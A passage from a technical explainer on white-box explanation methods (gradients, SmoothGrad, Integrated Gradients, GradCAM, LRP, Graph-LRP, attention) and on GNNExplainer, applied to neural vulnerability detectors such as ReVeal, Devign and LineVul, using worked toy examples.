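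SubgraphX uses this fact about the architecture as a shortcut but doesn't depend on it. On molecule graphs with about 25 nodes, a version without this shortcut took 865 seconds per graph instead of 78 and gave explanations of similar quality. The shortcut would probably save less time on ReVeal, because its eight steps can already cover most of a short function's graph.

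## White-box methods that read gradients, activations or weights

White-box methods use a detector's gradients, activations or trained weights, so they don't have to delete code and run the detector on what remains. A developer with access to these internals can calculate how the detector's output would respond to a change without making it.

### The gradient, alone and times the input

The simplest white-box heatmap is the gradient itself:

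r_i = ∂f/∂x_i

One backward pass through the network gives this number for every input at once, even for VulDeePecker's 10,000 input numbers.

The three-statement detector f(x) = min(1, x1 + x3) has gradient (0, 0, 0) at (1, 1, 1) because its score is saturated there. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes saturation as a strong global effect with a small local derivative.

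The sigmoid at the end of a detector saturates too, but this does less harm. At an output of p its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The chain rule multiplies all gradients for a code sample by this same factor, so the scores shrink but keep their order. Saturation deeper in the network can push the gradients for some inputs close to zero and not others, which changes the ranking.

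A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input:

r_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the difference between the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. Their example is a model that forecasts capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro earns more in the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the total and the second only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local attribution and the product a global one.

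Multiplying the gradient by the input gives zero for any statement missing from the code. The clean sample (0, 1, 0) has the gradient (1, 0, 1), because adding a read or a copy would raise the score, but gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0). Deleting statements also gives all zeros, so the plain gradient is the more informative heatmap here, although the statements it marks are missing and have no line to highlight.

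### SmoothGrad: an average over noisy copies

Gradients can also be erratic. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a human to notice and found that the partial derivatives for one pixel changed sharply along the way, while the network's classification stayed correct. They suspected that much of the visible noise in gradient heatmaps comes from such meaningless local variation. SmoothGrad averages it out:

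r_i = (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε_k), for k = 1, …, n

Each ε_k is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10% to 20% of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the same averaging can extend other gradient-based methods. In their 2021 study of code graphs, Ganz and colleagues used 50 copies and σ = 0.15, both tuned on ReVeal.

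This noise is too weak to change the result for the three-statement detector. At (1, 1, 1), the sum x1 + x3 varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The gradient is nonzero only when the sum is below 1, which happens in about one copy in 800,000, so a run with 50 copies will almost always return exactly (0, 0, 0). Raising σ to 1 would give roughly (0.24, 0, 0.24), but many copies would contain a negative amount of a statement.

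SmoothGrad behaves differently where the function has a kink. The sample (1, 0, 0) has a sum of exactly 1, so half of the noisy copies fall below the cap and half above it. The heatmap is about (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the absent copy statement gets the same score as the read that triggered the verdict.

### Integrated Gradients: an average along a path

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x′ and averages the gradients on the straight line from there to the input:

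r_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The path from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) runs through the points (α, α, α), where the detector outputs min(1, 2α). The gradient for x1 and for x3 is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that. Its average over the path is 1/2 for each, so the heatmap is (1/2, 0, 1/2). These scores add up to 1, the entire change in output between the baseline and the code.

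In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. With five steps, the three-statement detector's gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each danger sign gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the total with the true change in output and add steps if the two don't roughly match. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 steps for their malware detectors and 256 for VulDeePecker, whose embeddings have many more dimensions.

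### CAM and GradCAM: activations in the last layer

Instead of going back to the input, class activation mapping (CAM) stops at the last hidden layer. For a graph network, the score of node v is

r_v = Σ_k w_k · h_vk

where h_vk is the node's k-th activation and w_k is the weight that connects this feature to the output. GradCAM replaces the weight with a gradient, so it also works when more layers follow:

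r_v = Σ_k h_vk · ∂y/∂h_vk

Ganz and colleagues applied this variant to the last graph layer before the readout, the step that combines all nodes into one output. It is gradient times input with the activations in place of the input.

The three-node network from the start shows how much the choice of layer matters. Only read_number has a nonzero input. The score of 1.25 is the sum of the final activations, so its gradient with respect to each of them is 1.

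| Node | Gradient times input | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
| n = read_number() | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| p = malloc(n) | 0 | 0.5 |
| memcpy(p, src, 8) | 0 | 0.25 |

Both columns add up to 1.25. Gradient times input assigns the whole total to the node where the signal entered, while GradCAM spreads it over the nodes where the signal ended up. If GradCAM highlights malloc, an engineer can't conclude that anything in the malloc line itself raised the score.

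### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back to the input layer by layer. Its guiding principle is conservation. The relevance in every layer should have the same total:

Σ r_i (layer 1) = Σ r_i (layer 2) = … = Σ r_i (layer L)

Several rules for the division exist. Warnecke and colleagues, like Ganz and colleagues in 2021, used the ε-rule:

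r_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] · r_j

Here z_ij is the activation of unit i times its weight towards unit j. z_j is the sum of these contributions plus a trained constant, the bias. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

To apply LRP to the three-statement detector, we have to write it as a network. One way is

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x3) − ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1)

At (1, 1, 1), the two units output 2 and 1, so they receive relevances of 2 and −1. The unit with output 2 passes 1 to each danger sign. For the other unit, the danger signs contribute 1 each and the bias contributes −1, so z_j = 1. With ε close to zero, the ε-rule passes −1 to each danger sign and +1 to the bias. x1 and x3 each total 1 − 1 = 0, so the heatmap is (0, 0, 0) and the bias receives all the relevance.

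If the bias gets no share, the danger signs split that unit's −1 equally. Each ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the heatmap is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The treatment of the bias therefore determines whether LRP solves the saturation problem here, although Sundararajan and colleagues and Smilkov and colleagues both present LRP as an attempt to address it.

The zeros follow from a proof by Ancona and colleagues that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. This result also qualifies the earlier example, in which two equivalent networks had different LRP heatmaps and the biases got no share. Under the ε-rule, both networks would get the scores (3, −1), so whether LRP violates implementation invariance depends on the rule and the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses the same equivalence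 for linear layers as a computational shortcut, because gradient times input needs no division and no ε.

With other nonlinearities, the ε-rule can fail badly. Ancona and colleagues showed that it multiplies by the ratio of a unit's output to its input. For a sigmoid with an input of 0.01, this ratio is about 50, so relevance can pile up on a few features. They found that the rule produced no meaningful heatmaps for sigmoid networks. The gated units in Devign, ReVeal and VulDeePecker contain sigmoids and also multiply signals together, so LRP needs additional rules for them. For VulDeePecker, Warnecke and colleagues used their own LRP implementation, based on earlier work on recurrent networks.

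### Graph-LRP: relevance of walks

Scoring each node separately doesn't show whether a node matters by itself or because of its connections. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations should start from the edges, which a graph network uses again in every layer. Their method, Graph-LRP (also called GNN-LRP), scores walks, which are routes that information can take from the input to the output, with one node for each layer.

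Relevance flows backwards as in LRP, but only along the chosen walk. At each step, a sending node receives a share of the relevance equal to

(edge weight × activation × network weight) / (sum of these products over everything that feeds the receiving unit)

In the three-node network, memcpy ends with 0.25. All of it came from malloc, which had received its value from read_number, so the walk read_number → malloc → memcpy scores 0.25. The malloc node ends with 0.5, half from read_number and half from its own previous value, so two more walks score 0.25 each. The last two walks end at read_number, and the five scores add up to the full 1.25.

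The walk to memcpy shows the path from the outside number to the faulty copy, which neither column of the GradCAM table can show. Adding the scores of the walks that use an edge also gives a score for that edge. Four of the five walks use the edge from read_number to malloc, and their scores add up to 1. Deleting that edge would lower the model's score by the same amount, from 1.25 to 0.25. Ganz and colleagues convert the walk scores to node scores to compare Graph-LRP with other methods, which discards the order of the nodes.

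The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. The median ReVeal graph has 333 nodes and 1,132 edges. With eight layers, it would have about 47 million walks if every node had the average number of edges and could also pass information to itself. Ganz and colleagues sampled walks, so Graph-LRP's heatmaps varied between runs. Graph-LRP with sampling and SmoothGrad are exceptions to Warnecke and colleagues' description of white-box methods as deterministic by construction.

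*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds the strongest walks without listing them all. For every position in a layer, the algorithm stores the best continuation towards the output, so it needs only one comparison per possible step. The time needed to find the strongest walk grows in proportion to the number of layers. The search is exact for walks through individual neurons and approximate for walks through whole nodes.

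### The same heatmaps with and without access

Ancona and colleagues also found that one query-only method, removing one part of the input and recording the drop in output, is equivalent to averaging the gradient along a path where only that part changes. For the three-statement detector, this path runs from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1). The copy keeps the sum at 1 or more along the whole path, so x1 scores zero.

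| Method | Access | Inputs it covers | Scores at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients | The code itself | 0, 0, 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.15 | Gradients | Close surroundings | Practically 0, 0, 0 |
| Removing one statement | Queries | One statement at a time | 0, 0, 0 |
| LRP, ε-rule | Activations and weights | The code itself | 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | The line from the baseline | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
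| Shapley values | Queries | Every combination | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

LRP has the most access to the detector's internals of any method in the table, but it returns the same zeros as deleting statements one by one, so access alone does not give a better explanation. In this case, it helps to cover inputs that differ enough from the code for the score to drop.

With white-box access, some good explanations take much less computation. Exact Shapley values for VulDeePecker's 50 tokens would take 2^50 queries, while Warnecke and colleagues needed 256 gradient calculations to produce a heatmap with Integrated Gradients. The saving is modest compared with LIME's 500 queries.

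### Half a token and half an edge

White-box explanation methods come largely from work on images, where a small change to a pixel's brightness gives another valid pixel. Tokens in code are discrete, with nothing halfway between `memcpy` and `strcpy`, so the methods take gradients with respect to the tokens' embeddings. A small change to the embedding of `memcpy` usually gives a vector that matches no token, so the gradient describes how the detector responds to inputs that can't occur in code.

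SmoothGrad's noise acts equally in all directions at once. For images, some noisy values leave the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that this adds extra noise to almost every heatmap, up to 12.62% in its experiment. The problem is worse for inputs that can only be 0 or 1, because half of the noisy values fall outside the range. Embeddings have no fixed range, so the advice to set the noise level to 10% to 20% of the range has no obvious meaning for code.

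Sundararajan and colleagues admit that their all-zero baseline for Integrated Gradients is not a valid text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can represent a word with no importance. This would need to be tested for the brackets and placeholders of a particular code detector. For a translation model, they zeroed all words but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence, which is closer to an empty text.

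For code graphs, Ganz and colleagues set all node features to zero, aiming for a very low starting score. The edges stay the same, so Integrated Gradients divides the change in score among the node features and attributes none of it to the edges, even if the flaw lies in a data flow. The starting score may also not be low. The three-node network outputs a probability of 0.5 for a blank graph, so only 0.28 of its 0.78 would be divided among the features.

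A real program with a low score can be a worse baseline. Suppose the baseline were the rewritten PHP function from Imgrund and colleagues, which LineVul classified as clean. If its tokens could be aligned with the original's, Integrated Gradients would assign relevance only to the differences in constants and layout. Sundararajan and colleagues warn of this problem with adversarial images and therefore want a baseline that carries no signal.

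Edges raise the same difficulty. In the three-node network, the score is 1 + 0.25a, where a is the weight of the edge from malloc to memcpy. The gradient is 0.25, and removing the edge also lowers the score by 0.25, because the score is linear in a. A real detector's score may not be linear, and no real program contains a partial data flow against which to check intermediate weights. Gradients also exist for edges that are missing from the graph. A direct edge from read_number to memcpy has a gradient of 0.75, the highest possible gain from a new edge out of read_number, but multiplying the gradient by the edge's current weight of zero hides this effect.

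### Heatmaps that come with the detector

LineVul and VulDeeLocator produce their own heatmaps from attention. For each token, a transformer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It combines them as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the key vectors. The product of queries and keys measures how well two tokens match. The softmax function turns these matches into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the output for each token is a weighted average of the values.

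Attention weights are activations, despite their name, because the network recomputes them for every code sample. A method that reads them is white-box because they are not part of the detector's output f(x).

LineVul's line scores depend on which attention weights a researcher collects. Fu and Tantithamthavorn sum the weights from all 12 layers, whereas Imgrund and colleagues use only those from the first. After the first layer, every token's vector contains information from other tokens, so later attention to the position of memcpy is partly attention to those other tokens. Using only the first layer avoids this mixing but ignores the other 11 layers.

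VulDeeLocator works on slices of LLVM intermediate representation, a form of code between source and machine code. According to Ganz and colleagues, a recurrent network reads the slice in both directions, an attention layer weights the result, and a pooling layer keeps only the top-ranked parts. This selection is a step in the prediction. The recurrent network may already have carried information from the discarded statements into the parts that remain, so those statements could still have influenced the prediction.

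### Does attention explain a prediction?

A high attention weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. Suppose a bracket has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while memcpy has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 4. The bracket contributes 0.09 to the weighted average and memcpy contributes 0.4, but a heatmap of attention weights ranks the bracket first. Attention also doesn't depend on the label being explained, so LineVul's heatmap is the same for the labels "vulnerable" and "clean".

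Sundararajan and colleagues object that attention is only one of several routes by which an input can affect the output. In a recurrent network with attention, information also travels through the memory cell and the recurrent state. Transformers have other routes too, such as the connections that carry each token's vector past the attention step.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations. In their text classifiers, the weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores, and very different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. In the extreme case where two tokens have the same value vector, any division of attention between them gives the same average.

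Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that replacing the attention weights for one input at a time detaches them from the model that produced them, and that a fair test would train a whole model to use different weights. When they trained such models, the alternative weights did worse than the original ones in a simple diagnostic test. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one plausible explanation, so the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the original ones useless.

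Attention may reflect a vulnerability detector accurately and still mislead an engineer. Imgrund and colleagues examined a PHP function that converts a variable to a number without checking its type. LineVul's attention instead highlights a harmless line that fills a matrix with zeros, especially the tokens "float", "{{" and "}}". In the training data, these tokens occur together in 198 vulnerable functions and only 67 clean ones, although the full dataset has about 13 times as many clean functions as vulnerable ones.

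So LineVul's reaction to that line had a statistical basis. Rewriting constants in the matrix declaration helped change the verdict to "clean", which suggests that attention had highlighted something the detector relied on. The edits also changed the layout of other lines, so this is not proof.

Ganz and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Removing the lines that the built-in heatmaps of LineVul and VulDeeLocator scored highest changed the prediction up to 400% more than removing the lines that separate methods scored highest. They attribute part of this difference to the close coupling of detector and explanation, which makes the heatmaps more sensitive to accidental patterns the detector has learned. Pintore and colleagues, whose tests include attention scores, also found that non-vulnerable lines consistently bias the predictions of such detectors.

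## GNNExplainer and whether it is a black-box method

Devign and ReVeal have no attention weights to display as a heatmap, so explaining their predictions requires a separate method. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) proposes one that looks for a small part of the graph on which the model still makes the same prediction. The search uses gradients from inside the model, although work on vulnerability detectors treats GNNExplainer as the standard example of a black-box method.

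### From shared information to a loss

GNNExplainer's derivation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a detector that outputs p for "vulnerable" and 1 − p for "clean", it is

H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the detector is certain. With Y as the prediction and G_S as a subgraph of the code graph, GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph that shares the most information with the prediction:

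maximise H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H(Y) depends only on the trained model, which stays fixed during the search. Maximising the difference therefore means minimising H(Y | G = G_S), the detector's uncertainty when it receives only the subgraph. A limit on the subgraph's size keeps the search from returning the whole graph.

Taken literally, this objective can pick the wrong subgraph. Suppose the detector outputs 0.93 for one subgraph and 0.01 for an empty graph. The entropies are 0.25 and 0.06, so the empty graph wins, because the detector is more certain that it is clean. Ying and colleagues also give a version for users who want to know why the model predicted a particular label y:

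minimise −log P(y | G = G_S)

For the label "vulnerable", the subgraph now costs 0.07 and the empty graph 4.61. This is the version that GNNExplainer optimises in practice.

### A mask in place of a subgraph

A graph with E edges has 2^E possible sets of edges to keep. For the median ReVeal graph, with 1,132 edges, that number has 341 digits. GNNExplainer avoids the choice by giving every edge a weight between 0 and 1:

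ω = σ(M)

M holds one adjustable number per edge, and the sigmoid σ maps each number to a weight between 0 and 1. The model then runs on A ⊙ ω, the adjacency matrix with each entry multiplied by its weight. The mask can weaken existing edges but cannot add new ones. Ying and colleagues allow a separate mask for each type of edge, so in a code property graph, the control flow and data flow edges between the same two statements can get different scores.

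In theory, each weight is the probability that an edge is present, and the loss is an average over random subgraphs. Computing that average would take too long, so GNNExplainer runs the model once, on the average graph. Ying and colleagues justify this shortcut with Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex loss, but they concede that a neural network's loss isn't convex. Even with a convex loss, the inequality only guarantees that the loss on the average graph is no higher than the average loss over the subgraphs, and it can be much lower.

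With statements in place of edges, the three-statement detector, f(x) = min(1, x1 + x3), shows the gap. If each statement has a weight of 0.5, the detector outputs min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. But if each statement is present with probability 0.5, a quarter of the random copies contain neither danger sign, so the average output is 0.75. Ying and colleagues defend the shortcut by reporting that the search often finds good explanations when the loss includes some penalties.

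The full loss is

L = −log P(y | A ⊙ ω) + α · Σω + β · H(ω)

The α term penalises size, and the β term penalises weights between 0 and 1, because H(ω) is the average entropy of the weights and reaches zero only when every weight is 0 or 1. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) uses α = 0.005 and β = 1, the default values in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks.

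GNNExplainer trains the mask M the way a developer trains a network. In each round, or epoch, it runs the detector on the masked graph, computes the loss, passes the gradient back through the detector to M, and adjusts M while the detector's weights stay the same. Ying and colleagues used 100 to 300 epochs and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter separately.

GNNExplainer can also learn a mask for node features. It replaces masked features with values drawn at random from those that occur in the graph, because setting a feature to zero would not remove its information when zero is itself informative. In the three-node network from the start, for example, 0 means "no data from outside".

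### One hundred epochs on a code graph

In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz and colleagues trained GNNExplainer for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01. The three-node network, in which read_number passes data to malloc and malloc to memcpy, is small enough to follow what these settings do. Let a be the weight of the edge between read_number and malloc, and b the weight of the edge between malloc and memcpy. The network's score is then

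s = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.25a² + 0.25ab

The full graph scores 1.25. Removing the read_number edge lowers the score by 1, and removing the memcpy edge lowers it by 0.25.

Suppose both entries of M start at 0, so both weights start at 0.5. The score is then 0.625 and the probability of "vulnerable" is 0.65. The gradient of the score is 0.875 for a and 0.125 for b, so a small increase in a raises the score seven times as much as the same increase in b. Adam largely cancels this difference because it divides each gradient by that gradient's recent size, so every step moves both entries of M by roughly the learning rate. After 100 steps, both entries are close to 1 and both weights are about 0.73.

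| Edge | Drop in score if removed | Weight at start | Weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_number – malloc | 1.00 | 0.50 | about 0.73 |
| malloc – memcpy | 0.25 | 0.50 | about 0.73 |

The memcpy edge ends with a score less than 0.01 higher because its gradient shrinks less. If a later step rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, this gap becomes the whole range of the heatmap, with the memcpy line at 1 and the line that reads the outside number at 0. A real run starts from random weights, which could easily reverse the order.

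This arithmetic assumes that Ganz and colleagues also used Adam, and it leaves out the penalty on indecision. It suggests that a mask trained so briefly records mainly whether an edge supports the verdict, and little about how strongly. The learning rate of 0.001 that Ying and colleagues give in their appendix would move the weights even less. In one experiment, He and Mishne raised the rate to 0.5 to make sure the mask converged.

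### Masks that are equally good

Longer training would not remove every ambiguity. For the three-statement detector at (1, 1, 1), with a mask m over the statements, the loss without the penalty on indecision is

L(m) = −log min(1, m1 + m3) + λ(m1 + m2 + m3), with λ between 0 and 1

The weight m2 only adds to the penalty, so its best value is 0. Let t = m1 + m3. While t is below 1, raising it lowers the logarithmic term at a rate of 1/t, which is more than 1, and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, which is less than 1. Above 1, the logarithmic term stays at zero and only the penalty grows, so the best value of t is 1.

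Every mask with m1 + m3 = 1 and m2 = 0 therefore has the same loss, λ. For example, the masks (1, 0, 0), (0.2, 0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) are equally good. The last happens to match the Shapley values.

Among the tied heatmaps, the penalty on indecision favours (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) because they contain only zeros and ones. Which of the two GNNExplainer returns depends on its starting point. It returns (1, 0, 0) if it starts at (0.51, 0.5, 0.49) and (0, 0, 1) if it starts at (0.49, 0.5, 0.51). Neither heatmap shows that the other danger sign would also have been enough.

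The default penalties can even raise the weight of an irrelevant statement. Suppose the allocation's weight starts at 0.51, with α = 0.005 and β = 1. The size penalty lowers the weight at a rate of 0.005, but the penalty on indecision raises it at a rate of log(0.51/0.49)/3 = 0.013, where the division by three comes from averaging over three weights. The weight therefore climbs towards 1. In a graph with 1,132 edges, the upward push is several hundred times weaker, so the size penalty lowers the weight unless it is already above about 0.997. The same settings can therefore give very different results on short and long functions.

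### How much the heatmaps vary in practice

*GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of explanation methods for graph networks, isolates GNNExplainer's own randomness by running it three times on the same trained network. For explanations of size ten, the Jaccard coefficient between runs (shared elements divided by distinct elements) was about 0.5, the lowest of the methods compared. At that level, two explanations share six or seven of their ten elements.

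GNNExplainer looks steadier on code graphs, at least when measured by loss of accuracy. Ganz and colleagues (2021) ran it five times on each of three detectors, removed the highest-scored nodes and measured how much accuracy fell. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.008. However, the loss is averaged over a whole test set, and different heatmaps can produce the same loss. For the three-statement detector, removing the top statement has the same effect on the output whether the heatmap is (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1).

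Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested the feature mask instead of the edge mask. They trained networks to tell apart two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes each. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges connect random pairs of nodes. Barabási–Albert graphs grow node by node, and newcomers prefer to attach to nodes that already have many edges. Each node had four features:

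- its degree, which is its number of edges
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, which measures how many of its neighbours are connected to each other
- its core number, the largest k for which the node belongs to a part of the graph where everyone has at least k neighbours

Every network reached 100% accuracy, but GNNExplainer's feature scores changed with the type of network, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov had expected the degree to score highest, since the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. In many cases the core number or the neighbours' average degree scored as high or higher.

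The dependence on the seed is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than it seems, because a new seed also retrained the network. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that either the network or GNNExplainer may have settled on a different solution. Their expectation about the degree is also doubtful. If every new node in a Barabási–Albert graph arrives with three edges, practically every node has a core number of 3. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, the core number varies because random edges leave some nodes with fewer than three neighbours. A network could therefore classify the graphs by core number alone, and a high score for that feature would then be correct. As with the two danger signs, any one of several features is enough for the verdict, so different networks or masks can rely on different features.

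### The dispute over the label

Ying and colleagues call GNNExplainer model-agnostic. It works on any network that passes messages along edges, including gated graph networks such as Devign and ReVeal. It doesn't require changing or retraining the network, and none of its rules refers to a particular layer or weight.

Ganz and colleagues described GNNExplainer as a "black-box forward explanation technique" in 2021 and used the same label again in 2023. The 2020 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* also lists GNNExplainer among the methods that need access only to a model's inputs and outputs. It contrasts them with methods such as GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which work backwards through the network.

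This contrast overlooks how GNNExplainer finds its mask. In every epoch, it lowers the loss using a gradient that passes back through each layer of the trained network. Although the finished heatmap is not a gradient and the loss contains only the model's output, someone who receives only a score such as 0.93 from a detector cannot run the search. GNNExplainer therefore requires the same level of access as Integrated Gradients, and more than LIME.

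Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Don’t Paint It Black*, an early version of their comparison of explanation methods, classify two very similar methods as white-box for exactly this reason. RTIS and MASK explain image classifiers by learning a mask m over the image x:

minimise λ · ‖1 − m‖ + f(m ∘ x)

The norm ‖1 − m‖ adds up how much of the image the mask removes. So these methods look for the smallest deletion that lowers the score, while GNNExplainer looks for the smallest part that preserves it. This difference affects the result. For the three-statement detector, with λ below 1/2, the only best deletion mask is (0, 1, 0), which removes both danger signs. The difference does not affect the access the methods need. Warnecke and colleagues write that gradient descent can solve the deletion problem, "which thus makes these white-box approaches". Alexander Warnecke and Konrad Rieck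 co-wrote both that paper and the 2021 study that calls GNNExplainer black-box.

*Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* also places GNNExplainer in a white-box family, but for a different reason. It counts a method as white-box if the method alters the input or the hidden values and observes the effect on the output. By that criterion, deleting one line of code at a time and querying the detector would also be white-box, although this requires no access to the detector's internals. The paper's classification therefore adds little to the case against calling GNNExplainer black-box.

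GNNExplainer is not black-box under the definition that Chu and colleagues give for code graphs, which is stricter than the usual one. In their black-box setting, the explanation method has no access to the model's parameters, training data or layer gradients, and can obtain the probability only by querying the model with a code graph. GNNExplainer uses gradients. The best argument for still calling it black-box is that the usual definition concerns *knowledge* of the model, and a person running GNNExplainer never needs to look at a weight because standard software computes the gradient automatically. But the same is true of Integrated Gradients, which nobody calls black-box. The same question arises for Chu and colleagues' own method, CFExplainer, because it also adjusts a continuous mask step by step.

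GNNExplainer does resemble a query-only method in another respect. Like Integrated Gradients, it satisfies implementation invariance, as long as the starting mask is the same.

| Question | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|
| Does it work on any message-passing network? | Yes |
| Does it need only the model's outputs? | No, it needs gradients |
| Can two networks that compute the same function get different heatmaps? | Not from the same starting mask |

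Here, "function" must include the detector's outputs for fractional edges. The detector max(x1, x3) matches the three-statement detector on every real program, but it outputs 0.5 instead of 1 for the mask (0.5, 0, 0.5). With this detector, that mask has a higher loss than (1, 0, 0), and the tie between the masks in the middle disappears.

### What a query-only version would need

Fractional edge weights are a second obstacle for anyone who can only query the model. A service that accepts source text builds the code graph itself, so its customers can't submit an edge with a weight of 0.5, and they can't even remove a whole data flow edge without rewriting the code. A query-only version of GNNExplainer would therefore need at least a service that accepts graphs.

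If that service also accepted fractional weights, the user could estimate the gradient for each edge with two queries per epoch. The median ReVeal graph has 1,132 edges, so explaining one function over 100 epochs would take 226,400 queries.

Without fractional weights, the user can go back to random subgraphs. Each edge stays with probability ω_i, z_i records whether it did, and the gradient of the average loss is

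∂E[L] / ∂M_i = E[L(z) · (z_i − ω_i)]

The right-hand side contains only the losses of subgraphs with whole edges, so queries are enough to estimate it. In the three-statement detector, if every ω_i is 0.5 and the loss is 1 − f(z), only (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a nonzero loss. The gradient is −0.125 for the read and the copy, and 0 for the allocation. The search would raise ω_i for the read and the copy, and only the size penalty would change it for the allocation.

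This version would also remove the gap that Jensen's inequality allows. The mask (0.5, 0, 0.5) would no longer look perfect, because a quarter of its random copies contain no danger sign. The best masks would be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), even without a penalty on indecision, though the choice between them would still depend on chance. The drawback is that every step needs many queries, because the effect of any single edge is hard to separate from the noise when more than a thousand edges are randomly included or left out at once.

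A simpler alternative is to delete one edge at a time and record the drop in the output. This takes a practical 1,133 queries for the same graph, but an edge scores zero if another part of the graph provides the same evidence.

### Learned masks and the sign of the gradient

Ying and colleagues reject gradient heatmaps for graphs. They argue that the output can saturate, and that the gradient for 0-or-1 inputs, such as the entries of an adjacency matrix, may be very large but only over a tiny interval. Their own method also uses gradients, but computes them at many different masks, which can help with saturation. For example, the three-statement detector's gradient is zero at (1, 1, 1), but with a weight of 0.4 on every statement the sum is 0.8, and raising the weight of either danger sign raises the output.

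He and Mishne studied how much a learned mask adds to the gradient. Let z be the network's score before the final sigmoid, so that the probability of the label is σ(z). The loss −log σ(z) falls whenever z rises. The best weight for an edge is therefore 1 if z always increases as that weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if z always decreases, so only the sign of the gradient matters. For a network with a single linear layer, this holds for all edges together, and the best mask consists of exactly the edges that contribute positively to z.

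In the three-node network, raising either edge's weight never lowers the score. Even with the default size penalty, the ideal mask gives both edges a weight of 1, although one matters four times as much as the other. So longer training would not have restored the difference that Adam removed.

To test the idea, He and Mishne compared GNNExplainer with a very simple heatmap, Positive Gradients, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional:

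| Task | Network | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Does a node have more red or more blue neighbours? | 1 linear layer | 0.998 |
| How far is a node from the nearest infected node? | 4 layers | 0.847 |

The match is nearly perfect where the theory applies exactly, and weaker but still high in the deeper network.

The condition about the sign is much less certain to hold for vulnerability detectors. He and Mishne varied edge weights from 1 down to 0 and recorded how often the gradient changed sign. It did so for few edges in networks that classified single nodes, but for almost all edges in networks that classified whole graphs, as Devign and ReVeal do. He and Mishne suggest that the mask may still follow the gradient's sign at full weight, because the penalties push weights towards 0 or 1. Their proofs consider one edge at a time, mostly in linear networks, and their experiments did not include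 code graphs or gated networks.

Where the result holds, edges that count against the verdict and edges that have no influence both end up near zero. In a heatmap of code, a size check that counts towards "clean" then looks like irrelevant code. He and Mishne suggest running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label. In the task with red and blue neighbours, subtracting the second mask from the first gave a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients, including their negative values. An engineer could likewise request an explanation for "clean" to find the checks that a detector took into account.

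Whether GNNExplainer's hundred epochs are worth running instead of the gradient's single backward pass depends on the task. Ying and colleagues planted small patterns in artificial graphs and measured how reliably each method ranked the pattern's edges above the rest. GNNExplainer beat the plain edge gradient on all four of their tasks, which were about single nodes, and scored 0.875 to the gradient's 0.667 on the hardest. When Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for whole graphs, GNNExplainer led by 0.742 to 0.717 on artificial graphs, but the gradient led by 0.783 to 0.727 on molecules.

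### PGExplainer reads the embeddings

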